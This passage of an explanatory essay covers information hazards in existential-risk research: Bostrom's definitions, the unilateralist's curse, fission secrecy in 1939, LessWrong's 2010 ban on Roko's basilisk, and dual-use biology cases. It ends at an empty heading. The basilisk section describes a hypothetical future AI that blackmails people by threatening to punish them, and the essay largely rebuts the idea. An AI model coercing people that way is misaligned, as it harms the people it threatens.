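# Secrecy and information hazards in existential-risk research organizations

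## What an information hazard is, and why research institutes faced the problem

An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Governments have guarded military secrets on that reasoning for centuries, but the term is recent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in a paper he drafted at the University of Oxford in 2009, and it caught on among a small group of organizations that study existential risks, meaning threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Their researchers study how an engineered pandemic might start, or how an advanced AI system might escape its makers' control. A good answer helps people trying to prevent the disaster, but it may also help someone trying to cause it, or hasten the development of the technology that makes it possible.

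A philosophy institute or small charity usually lacks the classification rules and security officers that a weapons laboratory has for dealing with hazardous findings, and it depends on publication for its reputation and recruits. Its researchers therefore had to decide for themselves what to publish. Often they could not fully explain the decision in public, since a full explanation would reveal what they were withholding.

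### The organizations

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and directed it throughout its nineteen years. FHI wrote in its closing statement that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, credits it with introducing the concept of existential risk.

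The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For several years it mainly wrote and spoke about the dangers of AI, according to a profile by its funder Open Philanthropy. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to technical research.

Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker funded mostly by Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became a major funder of both biosecurity and AI safety. In November 2025 it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, and said it had helped the couple give more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

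The other two organizations are younger and work only on AI. Conjecture is a London company that started in 2022 to do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a California nonprofit that tests what the most advanced AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be.

### Data, ideas and attention

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom 2011) applies the term to true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm", wording that already appeared in the 2009 draft. The definition excludes lies and mistakes, however damaging. It includes information that has not yet spread, so an unpublished finding can be hazardous. It also describes a risk without saying how to respond, though people sometimes use the term as if it settled the case for silence. Bostrom wrote that in many cases the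 best response is to ignore the hazard, because the benefits of information may so far outweigh its harms that society still produces too little of it.

Nick Bostrom sorted information hazards partly by the form the information takes. Data, ideas and attention, three of his six forms, matter most for research on catastrophic risks.

A data hazard is a risk that comes from disclosing specific details. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. Critics later included the published method for building horsepox, a relative of smallpox. Working out such details without access to them is slow and expensive. An author can often address a data hazard by removing the details, since a paper's argument may hold without a particular table or protocol.

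An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. A capable physicist who hears that splitting uranium atoms might power a bomb can start working out the details alone. Even learning that something works can be enough. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, recounts the standard historical case. Governments hesitated to pay for atomic programs because nobody knew whether the money would produce a weapon. Hiroshima removed the doubt, and the Soviet Union expanded its program immediately afterwards. Redaction is little use against an idea hazard because a one-sentence summary contains the dangerous part.

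An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public. A person looking for ways to do harm has a huge number of possibilities to consider, and an expert who identifies the most worrying ones shortens the search. Biosecurity researchers often cite an al-Qaeda letter whose writer said the enemy's own warnings had interested the group in biological weapons. Hiding something also draws attention to it. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Ord gives a more consequential example. The American government's official account of the atomic bomb project, published in August 1945, contained one sentence about reactor poisoning, the build-up of by-products that choke a nuclear reaction. Officials removed the sentence from the second release.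 Soviet readers compared the two versions, found the omission, and learned from it that the problem was important.

The shortened form "infohazard" has a second meaning, which causes much confusion. On internet forums it often refers to information that harms the person who learns it, such as a deeply upsetting idea. Bostrom's catalogue includes such cases, among them the spoiler hazard of learning how a film ends and the "knowing-too-much" hazard of a witness whose knowledge makes them a target. A pathogen sequence instead endangers other people, most of whom will never read it, so it needs a different remedy. A warning label protects readers who may not want to know, but it does nothing to stop a reader who means harm. *What are information hazards?*, an explainer for the research group Convergence Analysis, was written to clear up misconceptions among people who already used the concept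 freely.

### Reasons to withhold and reasons to publish

The argument for withholding begins with the fact that publication is hard to undo, whereas a withheld finding can be released later. This difference hardly matters for most findings, but it matters a great deal if the worst outcome is a catastrophe from which there is no recovery. Bostrom argued that stakes of that size deserve substantial concern even when the probability is very low. He also noted that the genomes of smallpox, Ebola and the 1918 influenza virus are public, and that DNA synthesis machines keep getting better and easier to obtain, so the remaining gaps in would-be attackers' knowledge may be some of the last obstacles. Researchers are not neutral judges of their own work, because they tend to believe that their field deserves to advance, and journals and employers reward them for publishing results.

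People who defend openness reply that those working to prevent harm need the information too. A vaccine developer cannot prepare for a threat that nobody will describe, and an engineer cannot repair a flaw known only to a private group. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, because only people chosen by the argument's owner can criticize it, and a false alarm may survive for years among people who all trust one another. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that access to deeper secrets brings status, so insiders acquire a personal interest in believing that publication is dangerous. Each convenient exception to truthful reporting also weakens the habit for everyone, which Bostrom calls a norm hazard. And if a rival team will reach the same result in six months, silence delays its release by six months at most. How soon others will reach a result is probably the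 most important factor in separating strong cases for secrecy from weak ones, but it is very hard to estimate because the other teams may be keeping quiet as well.

### The unilateralist's curse

When several groups have the same finding and each can publish it alone, even careful, well-meaning groups will publish too often. The Oxford researchers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed this in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They named the effect after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to be the one who has overestimated the prize by the most.

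A simple calculation shows how strong the effect is. Suppose the true value of a release is −1, where zero means it does as much good as harm, so publishing would be a mistake. Each group estimates this value with an independent random error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. This requires an error larger than +1, which has a probability of 0.16 for a single group. With five groups, the probability that all of them hold back is 0.84^5, or about 0.42, so the probability that at least one publishes is 0.58. With ten groups it is 0.82. In general, for a true value *V* and *N* groups, the probability of release is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*, where *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is no larger than *x*.

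Nobody in the example is selfish, reckless or biased. The outcome depends on the most optimistic of the five estimates, which tends to get further from the truth as more groups join, whereas the average would get closer.

The same arithmetic leads to too little publication when any member of a group can block a release. Suppose a paper's true value is +1, so that publishing it would do good, and each of five reviewers has a veto. If each reviewer wrongly sees harm with probability 0.16, the probability that at least one of them does is 0.58. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, and they mention the vetoes of the United Nations Security Council. An organization that responds to the curse by adding reviewers who can each block release replaces a bias toward release with an equally large bias toward silence. Under the same assumptions, a majority vote of five would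 release the harmful paper, or block the good one, only about 3 percent of the time.

Voting requires the groups to know about one another and to discuss the finding, which may itself spread it. For groups that cannot talk, Bostrom and colleagues suggest requiring a higher estimate of the finding's value before releasing it. Each group should ask what the release would be worth if its own estimate were the most favorable of all, since only then does its decision change the outcome. In the case they worked out, where the true values of possible releases are themselves normally distributed around zero, each group should release only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two groups, or above 1 when there are four. They also recommend deferring to existing institutions that settle such questions collectively, and they group all these recommendations under a "principle of conformity".

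The model assumes that errors are independent, and it fits real institutes only to the extent that theirs are. Groups that read the same papers and hire one another's staff will tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, five groups would behave like one, and the probability of a bad release would fall back to 0.16. Their agreement would then be no stronger evidence than one group's opinion, though it would look like five separate opinions.

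The principle of conformity has also drawn criticism. Bostrom and colleagues, who proposed it, concede that history does not clearly support it, because much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their peers. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access presumably thought it wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, bases its argument on that concession. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, another reply, objects to treating the curse as a flaw in collective action that affects all agents as such. That objection fits the mathematics of the original paper, in which groups that allow for the effect can largely avoid it. Neither reply undermines the calculation, but there is still dispute over whether people in a given field already speak out too much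 or too little before the curse has any effect.

### The physicists who kept fission quiet

Seventy years before Bostrom's draft, a group of physicists had to work through these questions before there were terms for them. The institutes later studied their case for guidance. MIRI published a study of it by the researcher Katja Grace in 2015, and Ord wrote about it at FHI. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, gives the fullest account of the physicists' attempt at secrecy.

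In January 1939, physicists in New York learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron strikes it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had worried about such a discovery since 1933. If each split released more than one new neutron, the splits could multiply in a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible. Szilard wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to share results privately instead of publishing them. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" In March, experiments at Columbia indicated about two neutrons per split, and Fermi agreed under pressure from colleagues to ask the *Physical Review* to delay the papers. Leading British physicists promised to help. Niels Bohr doubted that the secret could be kept, but agreed to cooperate.

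Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris did not join the plan to withhold results. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of science, and he and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away. They also feared that rivals would publish first, and as far as they could tell, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group supported the plan. On 22 April, *Nature* published their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Physicists in Britain and Germany who read it alerted their governments, and official research began.

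Joliot's refusal to stay silent looks like a textbook case of the unilateralist's curse, since one group could end a silence that the others had accepted. But it may have shortened the secrecy by less than that suggests, because such an obvious idea would probably not have stayed secret for long. Ord notes that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction independently, within about a week of hearing about fission.

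The second attempt to withhold papers went better. By the summer of 1940 Germany was overrunning France, and the American physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send him doubtful papers before printing them. Breit circulated each one to a small committee of physicists, who decided whether it could appear. Henry Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account of 1945, called the system very successful and stressed that it was purely voluntary. Breit also addressed one of the French objections by telling editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so that the authors would still get credit.

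It is much less certain that the secrecy changed the war. Weart's best candidate is a measurement by Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, which showed that carbon absorbs few neutrons and so could serve as the moderator, the material that slows neutrons to keep a reactor running. Columbia kept the figure private in 1940. German physicists made their own measurement of carbon, got a discouraging result and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that the war might have gone differently if they had seen the American figure. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, give a different reason for the German choice. The best graphite available in Germany contained more boron, a strong absorber of neutrons, than any that Fermi's team considered, and the country had no source of coke pure enough to make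 better. If they are right, the Germans could have learned from the American figure that carbon would work in principle, but they would still have had none they could use. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarizes Grace's study, says that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project on average, but that it fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

The secrecy also had drawbacks. In 1940 Soviet physicists guessed that the United States was working on a bomb when prominent names disappeared from American journals. The German army sent research reports only to people it thought needed them. In the spring of 1941 Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, found that boron had contaminated the graphite used in the discouraging measurement. Walther Bothe, who had made that measurement and ruled out boron, apparently never heard this from Hanle.

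## The 2010 ban on a thought experiment at LessWrong

In July 2010 a user of the blog LessWrong posted a philosophical argument that, if sound, endangered everyone who read it. The blog's founder deleted the post and banned the subject. Unlike the papers that American physicists withheld in 1940, the post had already reached readers, and many of them wanted to know why it had disappeared.

Eliezer Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about rationality. He had also founded the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit that became MIRI, and people who followed its work met on the blog. Anyone with a few points from other users' votes could post there without an editor's approval. A user writing under the name Roko made the argument now called Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. It is a supposed infohazard, which on internet forums commonly means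 an idea that harms the person who learns it.

### What Roko argued

Roko imagined a future AI, far more intelligent than people, built to do what humanity would want on reflection. Such an AI could do enormous good, so it would want to exist as early as possible. It might commit to punishing everyone who had known about existential risks and had not given all their spare income to reducing them, because people who foresaw the punishment would give more. Roko thought the threat could work before the AI existed if its targets could predict the AI's behavior. Only people who had thought about the argument could make that prediction, so the AI would target them, including anyone who read the post and understood it.

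The idea of influence across time came from Yudkowsky's work on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Suppose two players must each cooperate or defect. Each gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so causal decision theory, the most popular theory, recommends it, and two players who follow it get $1 each. But if the other player is an exact copy, both will make the same choice, so each gets $10 by cooperating and only $1 by defecting. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory recommends cooperation in such cases if both players use the theory and both know that they do. The players don't need to communicate or even live at the same time. Roko applied this reasoning to a threat instead of a promise to cooperate.

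Most LessWrong users who commented rejected the argument. Once the AI exists, punishing people for old decisions uses up resources and cannot change the past, so the AI has no reason to do it. Timeless decision theory weakens that objection but raises another. Players in the game can rely on each other only if each knows enough about the other to rule out a double-cross. A blackmailing AI would prefer to double-cross its targets by letting them believe the threat and never carrying it out, since it would get their obedience without using resources to punish anyone. It would have a reason to punish only if people could tell a real threat from a bluff. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way, even on purpose.

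People can also adopt a policy of never giving in to blackmail, which leaves a blackmailer nothing to gain. And an AI with humane goals would be very unlikely to choose torture. These arguments are not a general proof, and *Roko's basilisk*, an article on LessWrong's wiki, acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out a complete decision theory that is safe from blackmail. But Roko's version requires an AI that is both benevolent and willing to torture, and people who can predict it in detail, and there is no good reason to expect either.

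### The deletion and the reasons for it

Roko had mentioned that one person at the Singularity Institute worried about the idea so much that they had terrible nightmares. Yudkowsky quoted the remark in an angry reply, partly in capital letters, that called Roko an idiot and announced a ban on further discussion of the topic on the site. He also deleted the post and its comments. Roko then removed his other contributions. The ban lasted about five years and was no longer in force by October 2015. Yudkowsky did not enforce it completely. Users could argue about the censorship itself, and by late 2014 they were discussing the basilisk at length.

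Yudkowsky alone decided on the ban. In his reply, he said he wanted to avoid giving readers "horrible nightmares" and giving future AIs a motive to carry out blackmail. On Reddit he later stressed a third reason, that people should not spread potentially harmful ideas that offer no benefit.

The idea distressed some readers, though there is little sign that this was common. In December 2010 a user called waitingforgodel posted *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* to protest the deletions, and several people described their reactions in the comments. One said the idea was the only information they knew and wished they didn't. Another had looked it up out of nervousness and regretted it. Others found it silly. One commenter did not take the original post seriously at first, but became badly upset after learning of the censorship and seeing how seriously others took the idea. This person attributed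 much of their distress to existing anxiety and depression. The ban probably spared some readers, but it frightened at least one who had read the argument without harm. A warning at the top of the post would have protected people who preferred not to know, without giving everyone else the impression that the danger was real.

Yudkowsky's view of the blackmail itself is less clear. In his 2010 reply, he warned that Roko had done something that might increase an AI's motive to do evil, and he referred to "a genuinely dangerous thought". Outsiders understandably concluded that he accepted the argument. He later wrote that he had never believed Roko's version, but was concerned about all similar scenarios in case somebody found one that escaped the obvious objections. The original reply partly supports this account, because in it he doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about such an AI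 knew the necessary details, and he was not sure that he knew them himself. He has conceded that he should have made clear that he was not endorsing Roko's reasoning.

Under the principle about useless and possibly harmful ideas, even a tiny chance of harm is enough reason to delete an idea, so Yudkowsky did not have to estimate the danger. He wrote that the probability of the idea being true was "irrelevant". This reasoning depends on the weak premise that the idea could do no good. Roko presented the threat from the AI he described as a reason never to build an AI with the goals Yudkowsky had proposed, known as coherent extrapolated volition. If Roko had been right, anyone planning such an AI would have needed to know. Yudkowsky was therefore judging the value of a criticism of his own proposal, with no second reviewer. Even when an argument is worthless, people who have heard of it are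 left wondering whether it is right, so explaining its flaws has some value.

### How the ban made the idea famous

In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer for $50 million to remove an aerial picture of her Malibu house from a public collection of 12,000 photographs of the California coast. The lawsuit drew attention to the picture, and in 2005 Mike Masnick, the founder of the blog Techdirt, coined the term "Streisand effect" for cases where an attempt to hide information makes more people aware of it. A ban can create an attention hazard even when the banned material is worthless, because readers assume that nobody would bother to ban something worthless.

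At LessWrong the effect began with the site's own users. A user called Waitingforgodel had threatened to raise existential risk by 0.0001 percent each time Yudkowsky censored something, and in December claimed to have done so by sending emails promoting a law that would supposedly make a dangerous AI more likely. Commenters calculated that this increase meant about 6,790 expected deaths worldwide, and most of them were appalled. Waitingforgodel also promised a website that would show posts as they were deleted. By this account, Yudkowsky thought the threat should be ignored, just as he thought people should ignore blackmail by an AI.

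The idea took longer to become widely known. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added the story to RationalWiki, a website critical of LessWrong. The editor inferred from Yudkowsky's comments that the blog's users believed the argument. RationalWiki later gave it a separate article, *Roko's basilisk*, which dates the name to early 2011 and its rise in Google searches to late 2012. That delay suggests that the deletion spread the idea only with the help of other websites, which found the story of the ban and repeated it.

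In July 2014 the magazine *Slate* called the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" and said that at least some LessWrong members believed its premises. The webcomic *xkcd* mentioned it later that year. In 2018 Elon Musk and the musician Grimes began a relationship after both had made the same joke about it, which prompted articles such as The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*. IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* quotes Yudkowsky's capitalized text at length and reports that Roko came to regret the post. Nobody can know how far the idea would have spread without the ban. The idea was lurid enough to attract some readers anyway, but the accounts that made it famous relied heavily on the story of the ban.

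### What outsiders did not learn

Yudkowsky deleted the objections to Roko's argument along with the argument itself, and LessWrong's users could not restate them there. For several years, RationalWiki was the main source on the incident. Its editors misunderstood Roko's purpose and thought that he was promoting Yudkowsky's plans for AI. Their mistake turned a criticism of the Singularity Institute's ideas into something like a threat against people who did not give it money, and the users best placed to correct it were banned from discussing the subject on LessWrong.

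Outsiders heard that Yudkowsky thought the argument failed, but not why. *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm*, a June 2014 post on the discussion site MetaFilter, introduced the idea with a passage explaining that he would not give his reasons because he did not consider open discussion of such bargains with future AIs provably safe. This does little to reassure a frightened reader, who learns that an expert sees a flaw but thinks it too dangerous to describe. Yudkowsky set out some of his objections on Reddit that August, four years after the deletion. He did so reluctantly and withheld others, in case somebody used his explanation to repair the argument.

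The secrecy also made it hard for LessWrong's users to judge the ban. In the December 2010 discussion, one user who had not read the post was glad it was removed, partly because they considered Yudkowsky the better decision theorist. Another had read it and thought the danger extremely unlikely, but raised that estimate after a better-informed acquaintance claimed that subtler versions might be more of a threat. Neither could test the judgment they relied on. It may have been correct, but their agreement added almost no evidence for it, just as five groups that make identical errors behave like one in the model of the unilateralist's curse.

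By the time of the *xkcd* comic, some users had lost patience. In *Todays xkcd*, a LessWrong discussion of the comic, they pointed out that RationalWiki's article was near the top of Google's results while Yudkowsky's explanation was scattered across comments. One argued that he could hardly complain that people learned about the basilisk from RationalWiki after he had censored discussion of it for years. Yudkowsky had posted another explanation on a Reddit forum for fans of the comic, where moderators removed it as antagonistic toward RationalWiki and later restored an edited version. LessWrong's own detailed article, published in 2015, quotes Yudkowsky's admission on Reddit that he "very foolishly yelled at" Roko before deleting the post.

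The rumor has persisted in places despite the late correction. In July 2026, the blog item *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* still described the basilisk as a "belief" that came from Yudkowsky's website. According to LessWrong's article, the press accounts offered no evidence beyond the moderation itself that users generally believed in the basilisk. The December comments show only that a few users took some version of the danger seriously.

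### The defense of deletion

This incident is weak evidence about deletion in general, because successful deletions go unnoticed. People remember the failures, so counting remembered cases would make deletion look hopeless even if it worked 99 times in 100. Forum moderators remove material every day without making it famous. According to one LessWrong user, a program on Reddit's technology forum deleted every post about the carmaker Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed.

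Yudkowsky's deletion of Roko's post was likely to be noticed. The post already had readers, and he announced the ban in an insulting public comment, where he told them the idea might be dangerous. He could have asked Roko privately to take the post down. A public scolding was a bad way to keep people from trying to repair the argument, and he had little reason to keep banning objections to it for five years unless he thought someone might succeed.

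Deleting the post more quietly would have avoided most of the publicity but made the decision even harder to check. Waitingforgodel complained that Yudkowsky might not tell users when he censored something. A moderator who removes posts silently can misjudge useful criticism as well as harmful ideas, and the author may be the only person who finds out.

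## The Future of Humanity Institute and dangerous biological information

Roko's argument could frighten only people who took it seriously, but researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford had to think about information that is dangerous whatever its reader believes, such as a way to make a virus deadlier. They advised governments on pandemics that might be started deliberately, and four of them co-wrote a paper on how biologists should handle dangerous results. They left much less evidence of how they handled their own hazardous ideas.

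### FHI's own practice

Anders Sandberg, one of the institute's first researchers, says in its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that FHI researchers helped other organizations consider their policies on information hazards and their approach to specific ones. He does not name those organizations or describe a procedure for FHI's own work. Neither his report nor the paper on biology shows whether FHI had a formal review, who would have run it, or which papers, if any, the staff withheld. FHI may still have had a review, since Sandberg warned that his history was incomplete, and an institute that withheld a paper for security reasons might not want to disclose that.

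Still, FHI's management style makes an elaborate system seem unlikely. Sandberg writes that the institute gave minimal weight to structure, process and hierarchy, which sometimes backfired, and that it held as few organizational meetings as possible. It grew to about 40 staff. Ough describes a 2021 resignation letter from Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created FHI's program for young researchers. Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who was disinclined to put effort into communicating with staff.

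In an online post, James Smith and Jonas Sandbrink, who was affiliated with FHI, invited public comments on their draft paper about how open science might help people misuse biology. They asked readers to email anything that might be an information hazard, and to choose email if in doubt. This let readers raise such points without publishing them, and left Smith and Sandbrink to decide what to do with them.

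The biosecurity work that FHI did publish would have been little use to an attacker. Conn (2017), in *The Future of Humanity Institute Releases Three Papers on Biorisks*, summarizes three examples. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie argued in one that the great majority of the risk of a global biological catastrophe comes from people, not nature, and in another that even a small reduction in the risk of extinction from bioweapons has enormous expected value. Cotton-Barratt co-wrote the third, which proposed that funders put a price on the estimated risk of an experiment and add it to the experiment's cost. The particular viruses that FHI's Cassidy Nelson discussed in *Engineered Pathogens* were examples that other scientists had already published.

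This could reflect deliberate restraint. But FHI's staff were philosophers and policy researchers, and they did not produce the laboratory data that would have posed the most serious problem. They were more likely to come across idea hazards, such as a route to catastrophe that nobody had described, and readers of their published papers cannot tell whether they left any out.

### Mousepox and bird flu

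FHI's main statement on the subject is *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett et al., 2019), a short peer-reviewed article by four of its researchers and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University. The article argues against treating each decision as a choice between openness and secrecy, because the danger of a finding also depends on who might use it. A rogue state might exploit a discovery that a lone terrorist could not. The article works through three famous cases of dual-use research, meaning research with both beneficial and harmful uses.

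In 2001 Australian scientists looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that they had engineered a mousepox virus that killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary form. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so a similar change might help smallpox escape its vaccine. The Australian government decided that publishing was safer, largely because another group might otherwise alter a contagious virus in the same way without realizing what it could create. Lewis and colleagues do not mention the scientists withholding any details.

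Some critics thought that information about making smallpox worse could only endanger society. Another group at the same institution said the result was predictable, so the scientists should never have done the experiment. If the result was predictable, withholding the paper would have protected society less than the critics supposed, since other experts could have reached the same idea without it. Some experts thought the paper had helped the field by showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough, which prompted work on drugs against smallpox. There were also stories of researchers who got a surprising and possibly dangerous result, threw out their virus stocks and published nothing. Such cases are almost impossible to count, so the famous controversies are a poor guide to how often biologists withhold results.

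The dispute over bird flu began in September 2011, when Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands described an experiment at a conference in Malta. His team had made the H5N1 virus spread between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached a similar result by a different method. Natural H5N1 rarely infects people, but about 53 percent of confirmed patients since 2003 had died (454 of 860). The 1918 influenza pandemic killed at least 50 million people with a fatality rate of around 2.5 percent. The laboratory strains were less deadly, at least in ferrets, than one would expect from these numbers.

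The papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government. According to Lewis and colleagues, the board recommended against publication. *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* (Evans, Selgelid and Simpson, 2022) gives a more exact account, in which the board asked the researchers in November 2011 to leave out key details of their methods. The board reversed its position in March 2012, after the researchers had revised the papers and said more about the benefits to public health. Both papers appeared that year, in *Science* and *Nature*.

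The board could not enforce its advice. In 2005 it unanimously approved a paper on the reconstruction of the 1918 virus, but the editor of *Science*, Donald Kennedy, said he would have published the paper even if the board had voted against it. The Dutch government tried to use export controls to restrict Fouchier's work. In 2014, two years after the H5N1 papers became public, the United States paused funding for some experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and new rules for vetting proposals followed. Redaction in 2011 could have addressed only a data hazard, because Fouchier had already told a conference that the experiment worked.

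### Botulinum toxin H

The remaining case best tests whether secrecy slows the correction of mistakes, because its main events can be dated. Botulinum toxin causes paralysis. By 1970 scientists had found seven types, labeled A to G, all of which have antitoxins. In October 2013 researchers at the California Department of Public Health reported an eighth, type H, from bacteria that had infected a baby. The antitoxins they tried did not neutralize it.

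The California team consulted several federal agencies, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and decided to withhold the toxin's genetic sequence until there was an antitoxin. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally required authors to deposit sequences in a public database but made an exception. Other scientists with federal approval to handle dangerous agents could still study the bacteria.

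One group that did so, at the CDC and the University of Wisconsin, found that existing type A antitoxin completely neutralized the new toxin in mice and in nerve cells. It published the result in June 2015, twenty months after the original report. The infectious-disease news service CIDRAP reported at the time that the toxin "isn't quite the threat it was described as."

Lewis and colleagues partly blame the secrecy. They write that restricting the toxin and its sequence severely limited the number of groups able to work on a treatment, and they use the case to show that too much caution can make a risk harder to assess. But withholding the sequence probably did not delay the antitoxin result by much, because a laboratory can test an antitoxin with just the bacteria or the toxin they produce. The CDC group had the bacteria, and by December 2014 it had preliminary evidence that type A antitoxin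 worked. This evidence helped to end the secrecy. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knew of it when they published the sequence that month, and Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC work, told CIDRAP that it had made the sequence less risky to release.

Earlier access to the sequence might still have helped. The CDC group found that the toxin was a hybrid with regions resembling types A and F, which could have encouraged other laboratories to look harder at type A antitoxin. But the California team had the sequence from the beginning and thought it differed substantially from all seven known types. The clearest drawback of withholding the sequence was duplicated work. Paul Keim, a geneticist who had chaired the federal biosecurity board, complained in a commentary that scientists had to determine the sequence again before the wider research community could use it.

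Slow sharing of the bacteria is a more plausible cause of delay. Keim thought other laboratories could have received them sooner, perhaps before the California team published. He was discussing this when he called it unethical to impede research competitors for personal, professional or commercial motives, but Lewis and colleagues quote the remark as a comment on secrecy in general. CIDRAP does not estimate how much time faster sharing would have saved. The department replied that it rarely dealt with such discoveries, saw no immediate threat and had chosen to proceed carefully. Toxin H is therefore an example, with known dates, of a mistaken alarm that lasted over a year under partial secrecy, but it is weak evidence that the missing sequence prolonged the alarm.

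Existing treatments do work, but the alarm was partly justified, because the California researchers had noticed a real difference in how the new toxin responded to antitoxin. Maslanka guessed that they had used an old military antitoxin that had lost some of its strength. That may be part of the explanation, but a 2018 review, *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, notes that a mixture of single-type antitoxins also failed in the original tests. It also reports that antitoxins neutralize the new toxin 20 to more than 500 times less efficiently than they neutralize the standard toxins used for comparison.

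Keim did not want the sequence published immediately, and he praised the journal for warning people of the danger while removing the details an attacker would need. But he objected that nobody outside could see the sequence, when vetted laboratories could have received it under a confidentiality agreement. He suggested giving such data to a third party with no stake in the research, or setting a date by which the authors must release it. Gregory Breit had made a similar promise of eventual publication to physicists in 1940. A deadline also protects against scientists using security as an excuse to withhold data from rivals.

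### Three recommendations

Lewis and colleagues want scientists to think about hazards before an experiment starts. Once scientists have a result, they need to publish it for their careers, and a public argument about whether they should draws attention to the danger. Official lists of risky work are of limited help. American policy at the time covered seven kinds of experiment on a short list of organisms, and a project outside the list could easily produce something worse. The paper therefore offers rules of thumb. A finding is more hazardous if it adds a lot to what is already public, if it supplies the hardest missing part of a larger problem, or if it makes up for something an attacker lacks, such as money or skill. Its danger can also grow as the technology needed to use it gets cheaper.

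Foresight will miss some cases. In *Options for Management of Potentially Dangerous Information Generated by Life Sciences Research*, Imperiale and Relman (2017) point out that some dangerous results surprise the people who get them, and others come from outside the laboratories that safety committees oversee. One of their examples, a mathematical study of how an attacker might contaminate the American milk supply, involved no laboratory work.

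Lewis and colleagues next recommend describing how much the information would help good and bad actors, starting with the worst plausible outcome. For toxin H, they think the worst outcome is a new weapon of terror. They favor at least limited disclosure because even state weapons programs have struggled to spread lethal toxins over large numbers of people. For mousepox, the worst outcome is the release of a vaccine-resistant smallpox, which could threaten civilization. The mousepox paper also supplied a larger part of what an attacker would need, so they would demand a stronger reason for publishing it.

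The kind of attacker also matters. If the only likely attackers are a few sophisticated states, they probably already know the easy discoveries, and publishing those mainly helps defenders. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, even an obvious idea may be worth keeping quiet, because most of them would not have thought of it. This qualifies the argument that secrecy is pointless whenever a rival scientist will soon reach the same result, since a would-be terrorist might never reach it.

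Finally, Lewis and colleagues advise releasing information in the way that most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. An author can check who is asking for sensitive data, or describe a discovery without pointing out how someone might misuse it. Scientific papers also seldom convey practical laboratory skills, which gives some protection. Lewis and colleagues admit that such measures have drawbacks and may fail as biology becomes easier to do. Sometimes no form of release protects against every threat. Publishing the H5N1 mutations helps people watch for them in wild birds, but may also help someone build the virus.

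These recommendations are sensible, but they leave the hardest decisions open. The article has no threshold for withholding a result and no rule for who should settle a disagreement. Its advice is usually to be cautious when a hazard is uncertain, because underestimating a danger tends to do more harm than overestimating it. The California team followed that principle when it withheld the sequence of toxin H, yet Lewis and colleagues use its decision as their example of excessive caution. Their comparison of worst outcomes helps to explain this judgment, but they made it after they knew that the antitoxin worked.

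### Horsepox and its critics

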